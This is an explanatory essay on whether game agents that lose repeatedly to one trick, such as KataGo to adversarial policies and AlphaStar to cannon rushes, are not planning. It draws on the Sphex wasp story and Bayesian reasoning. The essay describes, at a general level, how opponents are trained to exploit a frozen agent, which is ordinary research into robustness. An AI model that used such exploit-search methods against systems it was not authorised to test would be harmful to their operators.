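# What exploitable repeated failures reveal about whether an agent is planning

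## Planning, stored responses and exploits: the terms

Some game-playing programs beat human experts but lose repeatedly to a simple trick that an amateur would see through. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a trained opponent that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, but lost to human amateurs. Observers have taken such losses as a sign that the program never looked ahead and only applied stored responses. Whether they are right depends on what "looking ahead", "stored response" and "repeated failure" mean.

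### Decision-time planning

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. They say an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. This is usually called decision-time planning, or look-ahead.

The evaluation condition excludes recitation, such as a program that outputs a memorized ten-move chess opening, which produces a sequence of future actions but predicts nothing. The influence condition excludes plans that don't affect what the agent does. For example, a network might compute a good continuation somewhere in its layers and then output a move that doesn't depend on it. The definition does not require accurate predictions or long plans, so a beginner who looks two moves ahead and misjudges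 the result has still planned.

Older definitions are close to this one. Classical AI researchers treated planning as a search for actions that lead from the current state to a goal, and neuroscientists describe it as choosing actions by the desirability of their outcomes. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, researchers have usually also required an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment responds to an action. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and accept any method of prediction, because otherwise a network without such a component could not count as planning, whatever experiments showed. They also exclude "background planning", in which an agent uses a world model during training to improve its behavior.

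### Amortized policies

A policy is a rule that assigns actions to situations. An amortized policy is learned through computation done in training, so that the agent can act without comparing possible futures. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) explains that to amortize is to spread out a cost, which here is computation. In one of its examples, a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

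The mathematical difference lies in what gets optimized, and when. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the expected payoff of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A planner uses look-ahead to estimate $Q$ for the situation in front of it, and then chooses

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

Training an amortized policy $f$ with parameters $\phi$ solves a different problem, an average over the situations in a training set $D$:

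$$\phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[\,Q(s, f_\phi(s))\,\right].$$

When it acts, the agent only has to compute $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, a blog post by beren, brought this contrast into discussions of AI alignment under the names direct and amortised optimization.

*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) sorts learning algorithms by the same contrast, and by whether they work out single actions or whole sequences. The scheme allows for an "amortised plan", a learned function from a situation to an entire sequence of actions, which the paper likens to the fixed action patterns of animals. So a long, orderly run of moves is not in itself evidence of planning, because an agent could produce the whole run without comparing it with any alternative.

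An agent that plans and one that doesn't can behave identically. In a small maze, each agent starts at a junction from which the north corridor reaches the exit in three steps and the south corridor in five. The planner simulates both routes on an internal map, counts the steps and goes north. The other agent looks up each move in a table learned in training, which lists "north" for the junction and every square of the north corridor. Over a thousand runs, both agents make the same moves.

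Now someone builds a wall across the north corridor. The planner simulates the northern route, finds it blocked and leaves by the south. The wall has changed the value of going north, but the agent with the table walks up to it and keeps pressing north. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) give the general reason in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*: a policy that maps situations straight to actions gets feedback from its objective only after it has chosen an action, so it cannot adapt when the values of actions change.

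Moving the wall distinguishes the planner from the learned policy only if the change is new to the policy and the planner's predictions account for it. If training included mazes with walls in many places, the policy could have learned the rule "wall to the north, so go south" and passed the test without simulating anything. The planner would fail if its map were out of date.

### Between the two

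Many real systems fall between direct and amortized optimization, which *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on that blog post, treats as two ends of a spectrum. One example is the iterative amortization of Marino and colleagues, in which a network proposes an action, receives the direction in which a small change would raise the estimated payoff, revises the action, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. The network learns how to revise during training, but some optimization still happens at every decision. The method narrows what they call the amortization gap, the payoff a policy loses by choosing an action without revising it. This is not necessarily planning, because if the payoff estimate comes from a learned $Q$, the network refines one action and never lays out a sequence.

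Distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the output of a slower system, also makes it harder to distinguish planning from stored responses. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, to score about 15 billion pairs of a position and a move, then trained networks to predict the scores. The resulting program has no search code. It scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. Its largest version reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Memorization cannot explain this, because virtually every new game contains many positions that are not in the training data.

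The policy counts as amortized because Stockfish did the searching in advance. We can't tell from the rating whether the network also compares lines of play somewhere in its layers. Ruoss and colleagues point out that networks of this type may learn to roll out an iterative computation from layer to layer, and theirs improved with depth up to about 16 layers. Hidden look-ahead could explain that improvement, but so could a richer set of pattern detectors.

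Look-ahead can be explicit or learned. In explicit search, hand-written code around a network does the looking ahead. In learned search, the network has learned in training to look ahead within its own computation. For example, Bush and colleagues studied a network that learned to plan in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, although nobody had built a search into it.

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built both an explicit system and an in-between one. In their "external search", a separate program runs the search and calls a language model for legal moves, resulting positions and evaluations. For "internal search", they trained the model on search trees in text form, so that in a single call it writes out a tree, evaluates the branches and names a move. Internal search falls in between because the model does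 the searching itself, but people designed the procedure and anyone can read the steps.

Silent search inside a network is much harder to establish, and people disagree about how likely it is. Powerful internal optimizers are hard to implement in networks with a fixed number of steps and no support for branching, according to beren. A reader replied to beren's post that nobody really knows what architecture such an optimizer needs.

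### How tree search works

Leading Go programs and some chess programs combine a neural network with explicit search, following the design of AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes that design. A policy network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, while a value network estimates the outcome of the game from that position. AlphaZero uses a single network, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, to output both the move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and the estimated outcome $v$ for a position $s$.

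Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. It runs many simulations from the current position, each of which follows one path through a tree of possible continuations. At each position, it favors moves with a high probability from the policy network, good results in earlier simulations and few visits so far. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it, gets an estimate from the value network, and uses that estimate to update the average result of every move on the path. Researchers also state the search's budget in visits, meaning the number of positions it examines before a move. When the budget runs out, the program typically plays the move with the most visits.

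Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, worked on the board game Hex and ranked moves during the search by the formula

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}} + w\,\frac{\hat\pi(a|s)}{n(s,a)+1}.$$

$n$ counts visits and $r$ adds up results, so the opening fraction is a move's average result so far. The square root raises the score of moves the search has rarely tried. The last term is a bonus from the policy network $\hat\pi$ that shrinks as visits accumulate, so the search can correct a poor initial suggestion. The constants $c$ and $w$ set how much the square root and the bonus count. In their account, the policy network narrows the search, while a value network reduces the depth it needs.

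Search also supplies the training data. AlphaZero plays against itself and records, for each position, how the search divided its visits among the moves ($\boldsymbol{\pi}$) and how the game ended ($z$). Training then minimizes

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

which pulls the value estimate toward the real outcome and the move probabilities toward the search's distribution of visits (the last term keeps the parameters small). The better network guides the next round of searches, and those searches produce better targets.

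Anthony and colleagues trained a network to play Hex using the moves of a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Without searching, the network then played about as well as that search, winning 87 of 162 games. When the network guided the search, the combination won 97 percent of its games against the search alone. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains a weakness of this loop, which is that search improves the policy only as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the method to language models.

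A program built this way contains both an amortized policy and a planner, and its operator can switch the planner off. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero's policy network had a rating of 1777 on its own and 2470 with 400 simulations per move. Such programs are good test cases for any claim about what a failure reveals, because nobody has to infer look-ahead from their behavior when the settings show whether the search is running.

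### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a perfectly chosen opponent gains against a fixed strategy. Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The value of the game, $v^*$, is what a player gets when both sides play perfectly, and a best response $b(\pi)$ is the opponent's strategy that does the most damage to a given strategy $\pi$. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall as

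$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

and average it over the two seats. Seen from the opponent's side, it is the best-response payoff minus the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the value is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper and has an exploitability of 1. A player who picks evenly at random has an exploitability of 0.

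Finding a best response requires searching the whole game tree, which is infeasible in Go because it has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points. Researchers instead train an opponent against a fixed version of the agent, which turns the game into an ordinary learning problem for one player. Wang and colleagues call an opponent an adversarial policy if it has learned to beat one particular agent by legal play without learning to play well in general. It can score at most what a best response would, so the amount by which its score exceeds the value of the game is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. Failed attacks don't give an upper bound, however many there are.

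Exploitability reveals little about skill. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play and an agent that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also asking how much training an attacker needs. KataGo was not a trivial target by that standard, although Wang and colleagues used less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Exploitability also doesn't show how an agent chooses its moves. It depends only on which moves the agent makes, so a planner and a lookup table that always make the same moves have the same exploitability.

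### Three kinds of repeated failure

An agent can repeat an error within one episode, like the agent pressing against the wall of the maze. The chess program of Ruoss and colleagues does this more subtly. Its input is the current position with almost no history, and in a won position several moves may all score close to 100 percent. The program may then keep switching between winning lines, delaying checkmate until the game ends in a draw or even a loss. In one game it chose a mate in five over a mate in three, although nothing ensured that it would complete the longer line. Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all scored above 99 percent.

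An agent can also make the same error in game after game. Wang and colleagues report an attack that won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo with its search switched off. That victim was a frozen agent, meaning that its parameters do not change between games and it remembers nothing from earlier ones, so whatever lost it the first game is still there in the last. Ruoss and colleagues added some randomness to their program's first five moves, partly to stop opponents from replaying a winning game.

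Finally, an agent can show a family of related errors, in which the moves differ but the underlying weakness is the same. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness behind their main attack persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against that attack. Their earlier attack, which caused KataGo to pass too soon, does not belong to the same family, because a simple rule about passing stopped it but did not stop the main attack. An observer therefore needs evidence of a common cause, beyond a long list of losses, to group failures into a family.

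## The inference from repeated failure to the absence of planning

People drew conclusions about planning from repeated failures long before game-playing programs existed. The standard example is the female digger wasp *Sphex*, which stings and paralyzes a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes inside for a moment, then comes out and pulls the cricket in as food for her young. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the version that philosophers and cognitive scientists tell, she does this forty times in a row and never pulls the cricket straight in. They took this to show that her routine involves no thought, even though it looks thoughtful.

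### The history of the Sphex story

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published the experiment in 1879. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how it reached cognitive science. H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells retold it in *The Science of Life* (1931) and compared the wasp's actions to cog-wheels that each set the next one going. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, who listed that book among his references, repeated the story in 1963 without Fabre's name and likened the behavior to subroutines in a computer's memory. The philosopher Daniel Dennett first quoted Wooldridge's passage in 1973 and kept writing about the wasp for thirty years. Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behavior that seems intelligent but is mechanical. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett asked whether people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

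Fabre's own results were mixed. In one colony, every wasp he tested kept going back in alone. In a second colony, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. The next day, in a different place, he found wasps that went back in alone every time, and he decided the second colony was the exception. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested a related species. Their wasp abandoned the routine after four or five trials on two days and after seven on another. *The Science of Life* reported the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

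Jane Brockmann published a much more systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of each of 31 wasps to 15 places around the burrow in random order. Twelve wasps went back in alone all 15 times, while ten pulled the prey in. Five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Results also varied between species. Gerard Baerends had seen one kind of digger wasp repeat the visit up to 20 times before it changed its behavior, and Walter Teschner found that a close relative stopped after three or four.

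The visit may not be a mistake. Teschner pointed out that some wasps must enter the burrow and turn around before they can pull the prey in. Brockmann thought that re-entering was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck. An animal that weighed the consequences might therefore repeat the visit.

Keijzer concludes that endless repetition is not the standard result and that cognitive scientists repeatedly neglected the counterevidence. One of his hypotheses about why is that both sides of an old dispute could use the story. Fabre could use it to separate instinct from the human mind, and later materialists could use it to argue that human minds are mechanical too. Keijzer's other hypothesis is that people stop seeing something as an agent once they can control it completely. If he is right, people who watch an amateur beat a strong program at will probably react the same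 way.

Recent work on digger wasps of the genus *Ammophila* shows how little one rigid routine reveals about the rest of an animal's behavior. Days after laying an egg, these wasps return to the nest to check on the larva, a different visit from the one in Fabre's experiment. Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, offered them caterpillars just before and just after this check. Before the check, 22 of 25 wasps rejected the caterpillar, but afterwards, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it. The University of Exeter describes a field study in which mothers remembered up to nine nests at once and took only 1.5 percent of 1,293 food deliveries to another wasp's nest. When researchers swapped in a larger caterpillar at the start, the mother waited longer before bringing more. Fabre's experiment could not have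 revealed any of these abilities, but they don't establish planning either, because a learned or inherited rule that uses remembered facts could produce all of them.

### The argument in premises

Applied to a program that keeps losing to one trick, the inference runs as follows:

1. An agent that plans would foresee the loss.
2. An agent that foresaw the loss would avoid it.
3. This agent does not avoid it.
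4. Therefore, this agent does not plan.

Observers have made this inference about AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* records that AlphaStar lost a live match in January 2019 when the professional player MaNa exploited a blatant failure in how it managed its units.

The argument is valid, and anyone who watches the games can check the third premise. The trouble is in the first two, which are true of some planners and false of others. Suppose a chess program captures a pawn and falls into a trap that costs it the game three moves later. Look-ahead would have saved it only under four conditions:

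- Its model had to be adequate, so that it predicted the opponent's replies.
- Its evaluation had to be correct, so that it scored the resulting position as bad.
- It had to search deep enough to reach that position.
- Its output had to follow the plan, so that it actually played the move its look-ahead preferred.

Bush and colleagues' definition of planning does not guarantee any of these. Short or mistaken plans still count, and plans can influence an agent's actions even if the agent does not always follow the best one.

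Adding the four conditions as premises makes the conclusion much weaker. Either the agent does not plan, or its model was wrong, it misjudged the outcome, it stopped searching too soon, or it played something other than what it had planned. To conclude that the agent does not plan, an observer has to rule out the other four explanations.

The same problem arises in testing language models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish competence, the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, from performance, which is how well behavior meets the standard on a given test. They call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failed test always reveals a missing competence. A student may fail a math problem in her head but solve it with pen and paper. They give a close parallel in Huginn-0125, a language model that can repeat its internal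 computation a variable number of times before it answers. In one test sentence, someone tried to fit glow sticks into jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model favored "jars" as the missing word after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. Its parameters stayed the same, so the early error came from too little computation.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that failing a single test does not prove a capacity absent. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure shows a capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having that capacity. For example, a model that makes mistakes about the letters in "strawberry" may receive the word as three chunks and never have direct access to the letters, so the error may come from the form of its input rather than from poor reasoning.

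Someone determined to credit a program with planning could abuse this rule by saying, after any failure, that the program's model must have been wrong somewhere. That explanation should not count as "equally good", because it predicts nothing unless it specifies the fault. If the search is too shallow, for instance, a larger search budget should remove the failure. If the evaluation is wrong, extra search may not help, but correcting the evaluation should.

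The inference also depends on which competence the observer is asking about. A program that badly misjudges certain Go positions is less competent at Go to that extent, but it may still choose moves by comparing possible futures, using bad estimates.

### Repetition shows a lack of learning

The argument above uses only one loss, though much of the impression these cases make comes from repetition, such as forty visits to the burrow or a hundred lost games. The later losses are evidence that the agent did not change between games, which is a fact about learning and memory.

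Chess engines show that an agent can plan and still repeat an exploitable failure. They look ahead by explicit search, yet according to ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook*, they used to repeat the same mistake persistently, and a user who had found a winning trick could always beat the program with it. In *Learning in Bebe*, Scherzer, Scherzer and Tjaden (1991) attributed the problem to determinism. A program that searches the same position in the same way chooses the same move, so an opponent can copy an earlier win. The researchers gave the program memory by keeping its table of analyzed positions from one game to the next and adding a longer-term store. This worked in many games against the same opponent, but they could not determine its effect against different ones.

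In *What to do against a learner*, the chess programmer Ban (1998) proposed a simpler method, changing the program's evaluation weights slightly at random before each move so that it would drift away from a known losing line without any memory of past games. He also noticed that programs with memory did not really identify why they had lost. The move they changed was often not the losing move, and perhaps not a bad move at all.

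Neither remedy adds any look-ahead. A program with random variation searches about as well as it did before, but it stops losing the same game twice. An agent with no look-ahead could also keep a list of moves that preceded a loss and avoid them next time. Whether an agent repeats its mistakes therefore doesn't establish whether it plans.

The same holds when the losing games are not identical. ChessBase notes that an engine's stored experience applies only to the exact positions in its file, so the engine can fall for a similar motif again in a new position. Ban likewise warned that randomness would not protect a program from an opponent who had worked out that it played endgames badly. A frozen planner with a general weakness will therefore lose many different-looking games because of that weakness.

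A hundred losses to the same exploit provide little more evidence about how an agent chooses moves than one loss does. If the agent is deterministic and the opponent repeats its moves, every game is identical and the repeats add no evidence. If the games vary a little, the extra losses show that the weakness covers more than one position. The 1,048 straight wins against KataGo playing without search show that the attack is very reliable, but they are not 1,048 independent tests of how KataGo chooses moves.

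Living wasps, by contrast, can carry something over from one trial to the next. The twelve that completed all of Brockmann's trials had fifteen chances to adjust but did not. This is some evidence about how readily they learn from this kind of disturbance, but it is not direct evidence about whether they look ahead.

### How far one loss should move an observer

The strength of the inference depends on how much more likely the failure is without planning than with it. Let $N$ mean that the agent does not plan, $L$ that it looks ahead, and $F$ that it fails. Bayes' rule gives

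$$\frac{P(N \mid F)}{P(L \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid N)}{P(F \mid L)} \times \frac{P(N)}{P(L)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The second is the prior odds, the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities before the observer saw the failure.

All the probabilities that follow are illustrative. Suppose an observer thinks planning and no planning equally likely at first. Someone picks a trick in advance, and the observer expects it to work against 90 percent of agents that do not plan and 60 percent of those that do. The agent falls for it. The likelihood ratio is $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, and the probability that the agent does not plan rises from 50 percent to

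$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.6} = 60\%.$$

Once a frozen agent has lost to a trick, it will almost certainly lose to the same trick again whether or not it plans. Each later loss therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1, and the probability of no planning should stay near 60 percent after ten losses. An observer who treated the ten losses as independent would instead raise the ratio for the first loss to the tenth power and get about 58 to 1, or 98 percent.

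Even 60 percent is too high for most famous exploits, since nobody picked those tricks in advance. Someone searched for them, in some cases by training an adversarial policy, and the attempts that failed never became famous. The relevant event is then that a long search found some trick that works. If that has a probability of 0.99 without planning and 0.95 with it, the result is

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.95} \approx 51\%.$$

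Searching for an exploitable failure creates a selection effect. As an adversary tries more tricks, at least one becomes likely to work whether or not the agent plans, so finding one is weaker evidence against planning. Suppose an observer initially considers planning and no planning equally likely, and any single trick has a 10 percent chance of beating an agent that does not plan and a 5 percent chance of beating one that does. If one trick chosen beforehand works, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the probability of no planning rises to 67 percent. Now suppose an adversary tries 100 such tricks and, for simplicity, that their successes are independent. The chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.9^{100}$, or more than 99.9 percent, without planning, and $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4 percent, with it. Finding that at least one works therefore raises the probability of no planning to only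 50.1 percent.

Under the same assumptions, an unsuccessful search for exploitable failures is stronger evidence than a successful one. If a non-planner fails with probability 0.99 and a planner with probability 0.95, a planner is five times as likely to survive the search (0.05 against 0.01). After seeing an agent survive, the observer should therefore put the probability that it is planning at about 83 percent. This holds only if the adversary was good enough for those failure probabilities to be realistic.

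Trained adversaries also find weaknesses in people, who can certainly plan. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had volunteers choose repeatedly between two squares on a screen, with some choices rewarded. An adversary, trained against a neural network fitted to the choices of 484 other people, assigned the rewards to steer volunteers toward one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 to each. The 157 volunteers chose the target square 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent that equal rewards might suggest. In simulations, the adversary tended to place rewards on the other square when a person was unlikely to choose it, so the person rarely saw them. The task gave people little to plan, so the result does not show a failure of look-ahead as such, and it does not imply that the volunteers were unable to plan.

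Any report of an exploit should therefore state how much searching it took to find the exploit. A trick that beat a program on the first casual attempt is closer to the 60 percent case, and one that took a large training run is closer to the 51 percent case. Prior evidence matters too. If the program's settings show that it is running a tree search, planning is already so likely that no string of losses should tip the odds against it.

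### Failures that one step of look-ahead would prevent

The inference becomes strong again when the failure is one that almost no planner would make. Suppose a chess program can deliver checkmate on this move, plays something else and is checkmated on the next. It could have avoided this just by trying each legal move on an internal board and checking whether the game was over. The rules supply the model, a finished game needs no subtle evaluation, and a depth of one move is enough. The inference then depends substantially on only the last of the four hidden assumptions, that the program plays the move its look-ahead recommends.

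Such a failure can be strong evidence even if it is rare. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that it occurs in 20 percent of tests of agents that do not plan and in 1 percent of tests of agents that do. The likelihood ratio is then 20, and an observer who began at even odds should be about 95 percent confident that an agent that fails this way does not plan. A ratio that large also holds up much better when an adversary searches for failures, because an agent that checks every move one step ahead with correct rules will not overlook an immediate win in any position the adversary finds.

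Repeated failure is evidence only against planning that examines every move, because many searches skip moves that look unpromising. The failure must also be a bad outcome by the agent's own standards. A planner that values all wins equally may pass up a checkmate now because it expects to win later, so delay alone is weak evidence that an agent isn't planning. The conclusion also covers only the decision at which the agent failed, since an agent could look ahead in some situations and act from habit in others.

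Fabre's wasp may not fit this description, because going back into the tunnel before pulling the cricket in may not be a mistake. Pulling the cricket straight in is a single action with an immediate result, but it may be the worse choice if prey sometimes jams in the tunnel or if the wasp has to turn around inside. In that case, there is no mistake for look-ahead to prevent.

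## StarCraft: an agent without search loses to unusual attacks

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build bases and armies on the same map, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player starts with a few workers that gather resources, which the player spends on buildings, technology and fighting units. Each player picks one of three "races" (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. Both sides act continuously rather than in turns, and a game typically lasts about ten minutes. Players see only the areas near their own units and buildings, so they have to send a unit to find out what the opponent is preparing, which is called scouting.

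In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, StarCraft's highest league. It also lost games in ways that looked absurd to people who knew the game well, and some of them concluded that it could not think ahead.

### How AlphaStar chooses an action

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a neural network that computes

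$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z),$$

the probability of taking action $a_t$ given $s_t$, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the game. The optional $z$ describes a human strategy, such as the first 20 buildings and units to make. At each step the network selects one of roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions and sets the time of its next observation, on average 370 milliseconds later.

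This loop contains no tree search. Vinyals and colleagues call their approach "model free" and note that it avoids the trouble search methods have with imperfect models. They trained a value function, but the agent does not need it during a match. If AlphaStar looks ahead, it must do so through a learned search inside the network.

DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, contains two details that can look like planning but aren't planning in Bush and colleagues' sense. It shows some of the actions AlphaStar "considered" during a game next to a predicted outcome, and it describes the network as predicting the expected sequence of actions for the rest of the game. An agent can both forecast its own moves and estimate the result without comparing alternative futures, which that sense of planning requires.

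Explicit search is also hard to build for StarCraft. A chess or Go program can start its search from the actual position, since both players see the whole board. When information is hidden, as in poker, sound look-ahead has to reason about a distribution of possibilities, as *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) explains. StarCraft also hides information, and it has an enormous number of actions and thousands of decisions per game.

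### Imitation and the league

Training began with 971,000 replays of games by players in the top 22 percent. The network learned to predict what the human did next, and this alone made it better than 84 percent of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then adjusted it to win more often, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. Human data mattered because half-learned strategies lose. An agent that fights well with ground units does worse when it first tries flying units, and random variation will almost never produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use them well.

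The next problem was choosing opponents for training. An agent that plays only its latest self can cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where the agent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, forgetting each time how to beat what it used to play. DeepMind therefore set up a league of twelve learning agents and kept frozen copies of their earlier versions as opponents. Over 44 days the league produced almost 900 players.

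The three main agents, one for each race, were the ones DeepMind later tested against people. A main agent played 35 percent of its training games against the current main agents and 50 percent against frozen players from the whole league. The remaining 15 percent went to old main agents it could no longer beat and to past exploiters. Against frozen players, the chance of meeting opponent $B$ depended on $p_B$, the main agent's win rate against $B$:

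$$P(B) = \frac{(1-p_B)^k}{\sum_C (1-p_C)^k}.$$

For example, suppose $k=2$ and the agent beats three opponents in 100, 50 and 10 percent of games. It then plays them 0, 24 and 76 percent of the time, so it practices mostly against the opponent that beats it most often.

There was also one main exploiter for each race, trained only against the main agents. Like adversarial policies, main exploiters did not need to play well in general. When one beat all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league. The exploiter then restarted from the imitation policy.

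The six league exploiters trained against frozen players of every kind to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. Each time a league exploiter added a copy of itself to the league, it had a 25 percent chance of starting over. Exploiters were often specialists with weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

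A league like this can learn a countermove without any member reasoning it out. Suppose a main agent keeps its workers mining while an enemy worker builds gun towers beside its base. An exploiter that imitates human play occasionally tries this attack and wins, so training makes the attack more likely, until the exploiter uses it in most games. The main agent now often loses to a frozen copy of that exploiter, so the formula pairs them often. In a few of those games, the main agent happens to send its workers to destroy the half-built towers and does better. Training makes that response more likely too, until the main agent uses it every time.

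When it first saw a tower, a planner would predict what would happen if it kept mining and if it attacked the towers, then compare the two. League training instead compares the outcomes of thousands of finished games, and the agent learns only which response to make.

In its final test, AlphaStar played people anonymously on the game's public server and was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues note that this test does not directly measure how well AlphaStar resists exploitation by opponents who play it repeatedly. Opponents who don't know whom they are playing can't deliberately reuse a trick that beat AlphaStar before.

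### The losses

In December 2018, early versions of AlphaStar beat the professional players TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. The following month, MaNa won a live game against a new prototype that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) describes how he used a group of units to lure AlphaStar's army back and forth, which slowed its economy. AlphaStar kept making the same mistake until it lost. Because this happened within a single game, a lack of memory between games cannot explain it.

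AI Impacts gives three possible explanations:

1. The agent could not cope with the added work of controlling a camera.
2. It had not trained long enough.
3. AlphaStar had easily exploitable flaws all along, and MaNa found out how to use them in his sixth game.

Rick Korzekwa, who wrote the analysis, mainly suspects the first two explanations. The prototype seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. It had also trained only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December, and agents with that little training had lost to the December agents 94 percent of the time. However, DeepMind's internal leaderboard rated the camera version almost as strong as the version without a camera. Korzekwa found the third explanation hard to dismiss because later versions made similar mistakes on the public server. All three explanations are compatible with planning, since an agent that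 looked ahead with a poor view of the map or badly trained estimates might make the same mistake.

AlphaStar also lost to what players call cheese, an unusual and often early attack that wins only if the opponent does not know how to respond. In a cannon rush, for example, a Protoss player sends a worker to the enemy base in the first minutes and builds Photon Cannons, normally defensive towers, beside it. Huang, Wu and colleagues found in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar this way in the replays DeepMind released. They attribute its fragility to poor scouting, which left it unaware of what the opponent was doing.

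AlphaStar had some exposure to cannon rushes during its development. DeepMind's January announcement reports that they were popular early in the first league and disappeared later in training. For the later league, Vinyals and colleagues included a cannon rush among 17 strategies for testing the main agents, and results against those test opponents improved during training. But a Grandmaster can adapt the attack to the defense, so beating a frozen agent's cannon rush doesn't show that AlphaStar could beat a Grandmaster's. The matchmaking formula may also have contributed to the weakness, because it stops scheduling games against an opponent once the agent always beats it. The agent's defense could then weaken with little practice to restore it.

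Some failures occurred without an opponent causing them. AI Impacts lists games on the public server in which players believed they had met AlphaStar. Their opponent blocked itself into its own base with buildings, crowded its units into dangerous bottlenecks and kept using tactics that were failing. The 2019 LessWrong post *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, by orthonormal, describes a stranger case. AlphaStar, playing Terran, had trapped its new units behind its own factories. Terran factories can fly, so it could have moved one. Instead it destroyed a factory and immediately began rebuilding it, before the units could leave through the gap. A commenter traced the replay to a version from the middle of training.

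Later that year, AlphaStar played five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, and won four. In the game it lost, again playing Terran, it built only units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack. Serral survived into the late game and destroyed one army after another with stronger units, while AlphaStar kept producing the same units until it lost. According to a commenter, another player at the same event won seven of ten games against AlphaStar without a warm-up and had largely figured it out by the end.

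### "If I did X then they could do Y"

According to orthonormal, these failures had a common cause. The post describes AlphaStar as having a few solid openings for each race and superb control of its units, but playing neither creatively nor very responsively to the opponent. It attributes this to AlphaStar having no representation of the thought "if I did X then they could do Y", which would lead a person to do something else. Instead, many agents evolve together. If some of them come to play Y, agents that play X lose and are replaced by agents that play something better. Covering as many strategies as people do this way could take more computing power than even DeepMind could afford.

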